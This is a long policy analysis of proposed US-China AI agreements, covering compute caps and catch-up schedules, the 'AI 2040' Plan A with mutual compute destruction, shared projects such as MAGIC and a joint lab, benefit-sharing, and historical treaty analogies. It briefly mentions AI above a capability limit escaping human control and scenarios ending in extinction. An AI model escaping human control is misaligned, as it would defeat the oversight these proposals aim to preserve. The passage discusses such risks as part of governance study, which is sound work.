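A combined rule would avoid the worst outcomes. China could add compute until it had 9 units or until six years had passed, whichever came first, and the United States would promise a minimum supply of chips or equipment in the meantime. China's compute would need to grow by 44% a year to reach 9 units by the deadline. The supply promise would matter more to Beijing than the ceiling, because without the promise Washington could keep China from reaching 9 units in time.

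### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal that includes letting China catch up is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the new scenario on 9 July in a post also titled *AI 2040*, calling its main path, Plan A, a recommendation "plausible enough to aim for".

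In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, when the United States has a significant lead in both models and compute. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030, when companies would otherwise have built it, to 2040. Companies train better models step by step in the early 2030s, pause in the middle of the decade at about the level of top human experts, and spend the following years using those models to work out how to make smarter ones safe.

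Kokotajlo set out four principles behind the plan in an interview published as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- **Slower progress.** Governments forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve their successors faster and faster.
- **Public research.** Data centres that train frontier models publish their designs, training methods and safety techniques. Model weights stay secret and customers' conversations stay private.
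- **Wide access.** Dozens of companies in several countries reach the frontier.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal breaks down, the new compute built under it gets destroyed.

The third principle follows from the first two. A company that falls behind today has to rediscover what its competitors know, copy their models' output or steal their secrets. Under Plan A, it could read their methods and would need only enough chips to use them. This would help Chinese developers, as well as companies in Europe or India.

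Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the two governments would control the chips. They would order chipmakers to sell only to licensed customers, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other country can inspect. Both countries would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. The essay calls this an "enforced tie", which favours China because China is losing the race.

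The plan expects 98.5% of existing chips to be traced. At today's world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5% would be 300,000, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China. By the start of 2029, however, the world total in the plan's scenario is about 200 million. The scenario includes a secret Chinese project with 500,000, or 0.25% of that total, and the plan expects that a project that small would need more than a decade to become decisive.

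Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where smuggled chips are. Even if Beijing wanted to comply, it might then be unable to prove that it was complying. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

### China's share of compute under Plan A

Under Plan A, China would catch up mainly in model quality. Once a Chinese company has enough chips to reach the common ceiling, its best model should be about as good as any American one. The number of copies each country can run would still depend on its chips, and none of the four principles sets the two countries' shares. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team has no strong opinion about the concessions in a deal.

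The shares of compute would matter a great deal, because Plan A aims for most progress after the deal to come from more compute rather than better methods. It favours compute because governments can watch or destroy a data centre but cannot withdraw an idea once it is published. If everyone knows the same methods, companies differ mainly in the chips they have. Plan A would therefore remove China's disadvantage in knowledge while making its disadvantage in chips more important.

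*Introducing Plan A* warns about unequal growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years, even if they started equal. In the paper's scenario, governments hold growth to one doubling a year by issuing compute allowances that countries can trade. That stops a new gap from opening, but a common limit on growth would also preserve any existing gap. China's position would depend on how many allowances it received at the beginning.

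One option is to let both countries add the same number of chips each year. If the United States started with 9 units and China with 1, they would have 20 and 12 after each added 11, which is the 5 to 3 ratio of the Washington Naval Treaty. After each added 72, they would have 81 and 73. The difference would stay at 8 units but matter less and less, and the United States would never have to stop building.

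Equal additions work only if the build-up is very large, and Plan A provides for one. A critical essay with the same main title, *AI 2040*, points out that the plan's privacy rules allow for up to 100 billion H100-equivalents of ordinary AI use, about 5,000 times today's world total. People who want a compute cap because they fear more compute would find this hard to accept. Kokotajlo answers that extra chips let developers choose safer methods that need perhaps ten times as much computation.

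### Destroying the new data centres

The new compute would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. A company that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away with the chips of 2033. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country disable the other's new chips.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and recommends using both. Chip designers could build American chips that need a regular code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips that need one from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres near the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, China could quickly occupy the American sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. He expects such an occupation to carry less risk of war than a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia.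 If Canada or Mongolia refused, he would look for other hosts.

The arrangement is meant to return both countries to their pre-deal positions if the agreement ends. If the United States had grown from 9 units to 90 and China from 1 to 90, the United States would lose 81 units and China 89, restoring the 9-to-1 ratio. China would keep the published research and any factories it had built, but it would have equality in chips only while the agreement lasted. That might be one reason for Washington to sign and for Beijing to hesitate.

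Under a simpler staged allowance that held the United States at 9 units, the threat of compute destruction would hardly be mutual. All 8 new units would be Chinese, so only China would have anything to lose. The threat can deter both countries only if both keep building.

The threat might not deter them even then. The researcher Tom Davidson's objection, raised in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that a country punishing a violation would lose its own data centres in return. Because much of its economy would depend on AI, it might prefer to let the violation pass. Kokotajlo accepts that the loss would be huge, and says it should be, because otherwise governments would use the threat in ordinary trade disputes.

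The essay criticizing *AI 2040* describes the opposite danger, that China could gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy came to depend on them less than America's did. The critic adds that AI experts would argue about whether a training run was dangerous, whereas radar can show that a nuclear missile is in the air.

Davidson would ban new data centres and allow better methods instead, so that there would be no stockpile of extra chips if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo said he would be very happy with this version. It would be much worse for China than the original, because a ban on new data centres is close to a freeze.

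### The authors' odds and the missing rules

The authors do not expect their plan to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give it a 3% to 15% chance, and the summary of the 80,000 Hours interview gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". Friedman also reports that they see about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. These figures imply a 2% to 10% chance that a deal happens and stays intact for a decade. Even with Plan A in place, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

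If the risk of failure were the same every year, a 48% chance of failure over ten years would mean about 6% a year. The agreement would then have a 12% chance of failing during the catch-up if it took two years, 19% if it took 3.2 years and 30% if it took 5.4 years. China would therefore want to catch up quickly even if it trusted the American government of the day.

Friedman doubts that any division of the gains would satisfy both governments. He also criticises the timetable, which gives the two countries about three years to build near-total verification. By his account, the authors themselves concede that much of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. Plan A needs both countries to be good at directing companies, building infrastructure and open auditing. Friedman argues that China is good at the first two but poorly suited to open auditing, while the United States has the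 opposite strengths.

The critic who wrote the other *AI 2040* essay is more concerned with how the two governments would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but it frightens American regulators. The president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic finds no rule for deciding such cases, and thinks this is because any rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

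Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better design, and still thought a loose arrangement with public research would be much better than the present situation. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a way to reduce danger, but a weaker one of it as a way for China to catch up, because a schedule of allowances will produce predictable disputes. China will say that chips arrived late, the United States will say that China has hidden some, and a government that loses such an argument will need a reason to stay in the agreement.

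### Why each country might not trust the schedule

Beijing has reason to doubt that American policy would last, since Washington has changed the rules several times on which Nvidia chips China may buy. A catch-up period of two to five years would probably include a presidential election. Friedman notes that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, and a president could abandon a less formal agreement much more easily.

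Steady percentage growth makes this worse because most of the gain comes at the end. If China doubles its stock every year, it has only 4 units after two years, and 5 of its 8 extra units arrive in the last 14 months. That is also when Americans would see their lead disappearing and be most tempted to stop. Equal instalments would protect China better. With 2 new units a year for four years, China would have 3 units after the first year, reducing the ratio to 3 to 1, and it would keep those units if the United States then broke its promise.

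American officials would have to believe that China will stop expanding its compute once it reaches parity. If China has been doubling its compute every year, it adds 4.5 units in the year before it reaches parity at 9, but then needs only 1.8 a year to stay there. Its chipmakers would have to cut domestic deliveries by more than half just as they were succeeding. China would have 10.7 units if it kept growing at the same rate for three months before inspectors noticed, and 12.7 if it did so for six.

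Which government has to trust the other depends on who makes the chips. If Chinese factories supply them, Washington cannot stop deliveries, so Beijing can feel more secure about its growth. But the United States would then face a country with equal compute and a fast-growing chip industry, after years in which American companies had bought only replacements. If Nvidia supplies the chips, Washington can halt China's catch-up at 9 units by ending sales. Beijing would then depend on American goodwill for every instalment and every replacement, and its stock could shrink if a later quarrel cut off replacements.

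Combining the two would divide the risk. The United States could supply most of the early instalments, which would narrow the gap quickly, while China received enough equipment to make its own replacements. Each delivery could depend on the latest inspection, so neither government would risk more than one instalment at a time. China would probably still build a larger chip industry than it needed, as insurance, and Americans would probably see that as preparation for breakout.

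### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have successfully delayed limits for poorer countries before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Rich countries had used most of the CFCs. Developing countries with low consumption could postpone the controls for ten years, provided they stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

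China and India did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. They objected that rich countries had caused the problem and now wanted poorer ones to pay for expensive substitutes. In London in 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and to set up a Multilateral Fund that would pay developing countries' additional costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. China acceded in June 1991 and India a year later. Both also had something to lose by staying out, because the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with non-members.

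The London terms dealt with the trust problem. They stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A country that did not receive enough could notify the other members, who had to consider its case before starting proceedings against it for non-compliance. Seven rich and seven developing countries ran the fund, and if they could not agree, a decision needed a majority in each group. Plan A has no equivalent provisions, but a staged allowance for chips could include both.

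China used its delay to expand CFC production. Rich countries ended nearly all of theirs by 1996, and China became the world's largest producer, making nearly 50,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. Its average for 1995 to 1997 became the baseline for its later cuts, so growth up to then raised its limit. China still used far less than 0.3 kilograms per person, a level that would have allowed it more than 300,000 tonnes a year. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China stopped almost all production in 2007, two and a half years before the deadline.

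The record since then is more mixed. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, and his colleagues reported that emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although production should have ended everywhere. Investigators found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using it. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen close to their earlier level.

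The illegal producers seem to have been private businesses that wanted a cheaper chemical, not part of a government programme. Beijing could honour an agreement itself and still fail to stop its companies from breaking it, much as Kokotajlo fears with smuggled chips. The treaty survived because the violation was small compared with what the treaty had already achieved, and because other countries could see the emissions fall.

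The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a country will accept delayed limits if it gets time, money and a share in decisions, and that China can build up an industry and then close it on schedule. It is weaker evidence that China would stop at parity in compute. CFCs were useful but had substitutes, and having more of them gave a country no power over its neighbours, so American officials had no military reason to mind when China became the largest producer. With AI chips, they would be most alarmed during the years when China was catching up.

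The final limit on CFCs was zero for everyone, so a temporary Chinese lead in production did not matter for long. A common limit on compute would leave both countries with large stocks that they could use against each other. Reaching that limit would also cost far more. At 2025 prices, 8 units of compute would cost about $400 billion, while the Multilateral Fund has received around $5 billion for all developing countries since 1991, though China would presumably pay for its own chips.

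Cheating would also matter sooner. Foreign scientists can measure CFC-11 in the air without anyone's permission, yet they still took about six years to report the new emissions. If China doubled its compute every year, it would go from 1 unit to 9 in just over three years.

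## Shared AI projects and shared benefits

Governments could also keep the 9 to 1 ratio of chips and share what the chips produce. In a shared project, several countries would build the most advanced AI together and decide jointly how to use it. Under benefit-sharing, the United States would stay ahead but give China access to AI services, technology or income if China accepted limits. China would gain power from a shared project only if it had a large say in decisions and could keep the results after a dispute. Most forms of benefit-sharing would make China richer without giving it that power.

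### A single project for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world permitted to build advanced AI. Carefully vetted scientists from member countries would work in a single facility isolated from the internet. All other developers would have to obey a cap on the compute used in each run.

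The United States and China could found MAGIC together, and other countries would be free to join. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, which has strong relations with both. The site would hold the chips for the largest training runs and presumably the weights of the finished models. Members would support the project jointly, but the proposal has no rule for dividing ownership or votes. Hausenloy and colleagues also accept that security might require limiting the most advanced research to a much smaller group than the one that joins the ban on outside development. China could therefore sign the ban and still have its scientists excluded from the laboratory.

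The lack of a voting rule is a serious gap because MAGIC would have power over everyone else's AI too. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that MAGIC set and revise the limit that other developers must obey, and maintain a "kill switch" to halt AI development in an emergency. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly other sanctions. If the United States and its allies held most of the votes, Beijing would be giving an American-led body authority over Chinese companies. If the United States and China each had a veto, as in MIRI's draft treaty, China would have far more control than its share of the world's chips would suggest.

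MAGIC would not change either country's stock of chips. The United States could still run about nine times as many copies of any permitted model as China could, but neither country would have the most advanced models to itself.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, published on the website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) proposed a laboratory that China would help found. They argue that the United States could give China a copy of its best model and still use the original, and that if both countries always had the same model, neither could win a race. But each government would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one secret. To solve this, Goldstein and Salib would have both countries build their best model in the same place.

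The laboratory would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it until it had the world's largest stock of compute. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would also have roughly equal shares of inference compute, which is used to run finished models. Goldstein and Salib point out that a shared model is of little use to a country with far fewer chips to run it on.

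How much this helps China depends on how much compute the split covers. Suppose each country gave the laboratory a fifth of its compute, 1.8 units from the United States and 0.2 from China, and each then used half of the total. The United States could then use 8.2 units and China 1.8, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. If the split covered all compute, each country would have 5 units, as it would under an equal national cap at 5. But American companies would hand four units to Chinese users instead of switching them off, which Washington would probably find even harder to accept.

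Goldstein and Salib do not say how the two governments would settle disagreements or where the chips and weights would sit. Two equal partners can easily deadlock, and whichever government had the chips and weights on its territory would keep the laboratory if the partnership ended. The American government, for example, could take over data centres in Texas in a day.

The laboratory also would not slow AI down by itself. Its purpose is to have the best models in the world, so it would have to move faster than Google and Anthropic unless a cap held those companies back. With such a cap, the laboratory would closely resemble MAGIC with two members.

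### Forethought's project and the Intelsat model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, has the most exact rules and the smallest role for China. The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would divide ownership as follows:

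- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have stopped training frontier models on their own
- 23% for sale to other countries and to companies

Votes would be allocated by ownership, but companies would have no votes. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

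The founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision alone. Even if China bought the entire 23% and voted with every country that shared the 10%, together they would have 33%, just short of the third needed to block it. China could block a decision only by winning over some of America's allies.

Forethought would invite China to join as an ordinary member, because it presumes that Washington would not accept China as a founder. It leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make Chinese membership more likely. If China stayed out but stopped training frontier models, it could still be a customer, buying restricted access to the project's models, trading in AI products and receiving a little of the profit. Countries would share 10% of the project, half of it divided equally and half by population, which would give China about 0.9%. A non-member that kept training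 frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought included these safeguards to stop the United States from seizing the project. China would control none of these safeguards, although it has the most to fear from such a seizure.

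**Control of the three projects**

| | MAGIC | Joint laboratory | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for or owns the compute | Members jointly, in unspecified shares | Both governments | Investors, with 52% for the United States |
| Votes | No rule | No rule | In proportion to ownership, for countries only |
| Location of the chips | One neutral site, perhaps Singapore | Unspecified | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
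| Location of the weights | Presumably inside the facility | Unspecified, with a version for each country | Divided among the founders |
| China's role | Possible co-founder | Equal founder | Minority partner or customer |

Forethought took its model from Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over poorer countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of long-distance telephone lines, which gave the United States 60.1%, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so it had to win some European support.

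America's partners accepted this partly because the arrangement was temporary. The United States promised to renegotiate, and new rules in 1973 capped its share of the votes at 40%. Forethought's AI project would also replace its first rules with permanent ones, either within five years of building artificial general intelligence or in 2045, whichever came first. But the delay matters much more for AI than it did for satellites, because the project might already have built the systems China was worried about by the time China could ask for a larger share.

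Intelsat is good evidence that countries will accept a minority share in a valuable project, but its founders were mostly American allies. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, which stayed small. China joined Intelsat in 1977, when the network was already working and China had no comparable system of its own to give up. To join a shared AI project, China would have to stop some of the most advanced AI work in the world.

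### The danger inside an exempt project

A cap that exempts an international laboratory is harder to defend than a ban without exceptions, because its supporters must explain why a dangerous machine becomes acceptable when a particular group builds it. If AI above the limit might escape human control, the laboratory could lose control of it too. Other developers will ask why only one project may exceed the limit if doing so is safe.

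Miotti proposes that MAGIC build more powerful systems only after its researchers and world leaders have compelling evidence that this would be safe. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that it start with models no more capable than existing ones, redesign them to be easier to understand, and stop whenever it cannot prove that they are safe. A project with no competitors could wait for years without falling behind.

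This addresses the danger of haste well, but the technical problem less well. Miotti concedes that experts do not know how to show that an advanced system is safe. World leaders would therefore have to decide on incomplete evidence, while hoping for new medicines and enormous wealth. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil, is more cautious and makes no exception for an existing project. Governments would negotiate the creation of an agency to study how to control powerful AI, and the agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

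Forethought's project fits poorly with a cap meant to slow AI down. Its training runs might be three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and it would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought accepts that this would speed up development, but thinks a large lead over all competitors would let the project pause at the most dangerous moments. That might work if the project really had such a lead and its managers were willing to use it to pause.

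For China, such a project could be worse than a freeze. Under a freeze, Chinese companies could keep working with the chips they have and might stay within months of the best American models. Forethought's plan would hold them at a fixed limit while an American-led project went far beyond it. An exemption therefore appeals to Beijing only if China has enough control over the exempt project.

### Secrets in a shared laboratory

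Joint work would also give Chinese researchers many of the unpublished methods that American companies use. The researchers would keep that knowledge even if the partnership lasted only a few years. American officials who want to limit China's access even to finished models would probably oppose such a partnership strongly.

Goldstein and Salib reply that leaks between the two countries would be "a feature", because each researcher's ideas would improve the shared model and neither government would have to fear a secret breakthrough by the other. Plan A would go further by making the research public, which would give everyone the methods. The United States may also lose less than it appears to, if its lead in models is as easy to steal as Parrack thinks. American companies would still have most of the chips if the laboratory broke up.

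Forethought and Hausenloy and colleagues would instead restrict access to the project's secrets. Forethought suggests full technical access for a few founding members and limited access for the rest. Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC would divide its scientists into groups that know only their own part of the work, and would check research before sharing it even with member governments. Their reasons concern safety as well as politics. If a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model leaked, it could be used to make the largest models much more powerful.

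These replies conflict. The laboratory can reassure Beijing if Chinese scientists work on everything, but then it cannot protect American secrets. Limiting them to harmless parts protects the secrets but leaves Beijing guessing about the rest. Intelsat had a mild version of this problem even among friendly countries, because American arms-export rules limited its access to technical information from military satellites.

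As a compromise, staff from both countries could see what the project was training, how much compute it used and the results of its safety tests, while a smaller group handled the training methods. China would then know whether the project was keeping to its rules, but it could not rebuild the model if the project failed.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed something like MAGIC for nuclear energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had recommended that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have a clear warning and plants on their own soil.

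Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violations and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working. It would also release its nuclear knowledge in stages.

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union also expected the Americans and their friends to have a majority on the authority. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. The United States would then have lost its bombs before anyone could check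 whether the Soviet Union was building some.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, using a design its spies had taken from the American programme.

A shared AI project would revive the dispute over who had to move first. If China had to stop its frontier training before it received votes, chips or access to the laboratory, it would be in the position the Soviet Union faced under the Baruch Plan. The United States would share Baruch's worry if it had to hand over compute before inspectors could check China's data centres. Splitting the exchange into many small steps, as with chip deliveries under a staged allowance, could lessen both problems.

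Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he might have refused any plan that stopped it. The United States also weakened its own offer by testing two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. China's position today is stronger than the Soviet Union's was in one respect, because China already has advanced AI and would not be negotiating with a country that had a monopoly.

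### Chips, models, technology and income

Sharing benefits would require less of the United States than sharing AI projects, because Washington would keep control of the frontier. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three approaches: sharing the resources for making AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. Chips and other technology affect China's power differently, so it helps to consider them separately.

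Chips could ease a fear about power if they were in China and under Chinese control. But shipping them there would change the compute ratio, so it would be a form of catch-up. Dennis and colleagues expect leading states to resist this. They suggest shared pools of chips or subsidies for cloud computing instead, but a cloud provider can reduce or withdraw its service at any time.

**Access to American models** would mainly ease Chinese fears about poverty. In January 2025 the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not offer them in China, so legal access would benefit Chinese firms, hospitals and universities. But China has good models of its own, and its army could hardly rely on a system that an American company runs and monitors.

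**Technology** varies in how much it would add to China's power. A new medicine would make people healthier without changing the balance of power, but training methods and the know-how to make advanced chips would strengthen China permanently, because Washington could not take the knowledge back. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing such technology could intensify a race by persuading a country that had given up on winning to compete after all. That risk is smaller with China, which is already competing.

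**Income** could come from company profits, taxes or shares in AI companies. The sums would have to be huge to interest China. If the United States gave it 0.7% of American national income, the UN's target for a rich country's entire foreign aid, China would receive roughly $200 billion a year, or about 1% of its own economy. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded that target in 2023, and Congress would be unlikely to approve that much for China. Even with the money, China could not buy advanced chips unless Washington let companies sell them.

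The moral case for sharing benefits does not settle who should hold power either. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, but they separate this from a right to help govern it. One of their five arguments starts from human rights to food, health and education, and they acknowledge that it weakens as people's basic needs are met. It therefore supports the poorest countries' claims more strongly than China's.

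Much of the policy literature also focuses on those countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents benefit-sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. China is close to the forefront, and it also wants to provide benefits to others. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, it names shared benefits as a basic principle and promises AI infrastructure and services to developing countries. An offer that treated China as a recipient of American generosity might offend Beijing even if the terms were good.

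*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how Washington could use offers to share the gains from AI, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which changes the two countries' relative strength. It suggests that sharing benefits might not persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China could fear that the United States would break the agreement, keep the technology and leave China with almost nothing. Washington might then have to offer national security technology or a share in decisions about its most advanced models.

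### Access that Washington can switch off

Remote access could give China equal use of computing power while leaving the United States able to withdraw it. Suppose American companies rented 4 of their 9 units to Chinese users, and China had 1 unit of its own. Each country could then use 5 units. If the United States ended the arrangement, it would return to 9 units and China would fall to 1 on the same day. If the 4 units were in China, it would keep them after a quarrel and lose them gradually over about five years as they wore out.

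The dependence would also grow with time. In the first year, a Chinese bank or factory that lost access to an American model could go back to its old methods. After five years, it might have retrained its staff, rebuilt its software around the model and stopped paying for a Chinese alternative. Losing access would then do much more damage, so the threat of cutting it off would give Washington more influence. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared access in this way to force policies on weaker ones. They also describe a state that restricts trade in a technology and then offers to ease the restrictions in return for concessions, which a Chinese official could easily read as a description of American chip policy.

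Some arrangements would make access harder to withdraw. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a project for the United States and its allies, considers transferring the finished model to a licensed organisation in each participating country. That organisation could adapt the model and offer it to local users. If China received a model on the same terms and ran it on chips in China, the US government could not switch it off. But the US government could withhold the next version, and China would still have only its own chips to run the model on. The US government would also have to accept that China might remove the safeguards.

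*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps and penalties agreed in advance, including valuable assets that a country would forfeit if it broke its promise. China might pause some of its frontier work without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. These measures could work while each country can still hurt the other. The essay warns that they might fail once very advanced AI lets the leading country break almost any promise with few consequences. China would most need the promise to hold in that situation.

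China can also threaten to cut off supplies. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets, and its export restrictions in 2025 quickly disrupted some American car production. If each country depended on the other for something vital, both would have a reason to keep trading. But the United States can eventually find other sources of rare earths, while China might not be able to replace a much more capable AI.

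### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the largest test of whether countries will accept limits in return for technology. Article IV recognised every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose. Countries able to help others were to do so, especially in the developing world.

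The members received a good deal of this. South Korea had already ordered its first power reactor from an American company when it ratified the treaty in 1975. It later bought more from abroad and now exports its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps around 150 countries in areas such as cancer treatment, pest control and water supplies. Its main fund for this is modest, at roughly €100 million a year, or less than €1 million per country.

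Supplier countries restricted sales of the most sensitive technology, plants for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from used fuel, because such plants can also make material for bombs. South Korea long needed American consent to enrich uranium or separate plutonium using material from the United States. Members without nuclear weapons could therefore have reactors but often depended on others for fuel. Access to AI on American servers would create a similar dependence, except that a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it already has.

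India refused to sign the treaty even though it had much to gain from Article IV. It was poor and short of energy, and it had an ambitious nuclear programme. It refused because the treaty let five countries keep their bombs and barred everyone else from having any. It had also lost a border war to China in 1962 and watched China test a bomb in 1964. India sought a security guarantee from the nuclear powers but did not get one it considered reliable, and reactors would not have eased its fear of China.

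India received civilian nuclear technology without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India called the explosion peaceful. Suppliers then tightened their rules and cut India off from most nuclear trade. American officials who worry about sharing AI technology with China can point to this case, since help meant for civilian purposes contributed to a bomb.

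India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and still got much of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members. In 2008 the supplier countries made an exception that let it buy civilian reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs. India had lost more than 30 years of normal nuclear trade, but it never had to accept the lower rank of a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Nearly every other country joined the treaty, but many of those that could have built a bomb, including West Germany, Japan and South Korea, had American protection, and most of the rest had no nuclear-armed enemy. Dennis and colleagues note that the treaty's inequality has become more contentious even among countries that accepted it. China has no ally that would protect it from the United States, so its position in AI is closer to India's in 1968 than to South Korea's.

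## Whether China would do better with a cap or without one

A freeze would prevent China from reaching equality only if China would otherwise catch up. If Chinese companies would fall further behind without an agreement, a freeze would keep the gap from widening. The strength of Beijing's objection therefore depends on how fast each country's compute would grow without a deal. Beijing's response to an actual proposal would depend on its own estimate of that growth, which may be wrong.

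### Growth with no agreement

If the ratio of American to Chinese compute again starts at Parrack's 9 to 1, and American compute multiplies by *a* each year and Chinese compute by *b*, the ratio after *n* years is 9 × (*a*/*b*)ⁿ.

**Illustration: 9 units to 1 at the start**

| | United States after two years | China after two years | Ratio after two years | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
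| No deal: US triples yearly, China doubles | 81 | 4 | 20 to 1 | never |
| No deal: both double yearly | 36 | 4 | 9 to 1 | never |
| No deal: US doubles yearly, China triples | 36 | 9 | 4 to 1 | 5.4 |
| Freeze | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 | none while it lasts |

Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and that American compute triples each year while China's doubles. A freeze helps China in relative terms, because without one the ratio would pass 20 to 1 in two years. Under the freeze, though, China would have 1 unit at that point instead of 4, so its hospitals and factories would get less AI. The United States would have 9 units instead of 81. The freeze would probably appeal more to China's military than to its hospitals.

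If the two countries' growth rates were swapped, China would reach parity in about 5.4 years, and a freeze would prevent that. Each country would have about 385 units by then, or some 600 million H100-equivalents, so the example is not a realistic forecast.

The two patterns could also follow one another. If the United States tripled its compute each year while China doubled its own, and they swapped rates after two years, the ratio would climb to 20 to 1 and return to 9 to 1 by the end of the fourth year. A four-year freeze would leave China in the same relative position, provided the freeze had not set back its chipmakers. A shorter freeze would spare China the worst years, while a longer one would prevent part of its recovery. The length of a freeze may therefore matter to Beijing as much as the ratio.

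### How many chips China can make

Forecasts of Huawei's output suggest that the gap will widen for at least a year or two. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output, 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 comparison of the two companies' published product plans. McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and supports strict export controls.

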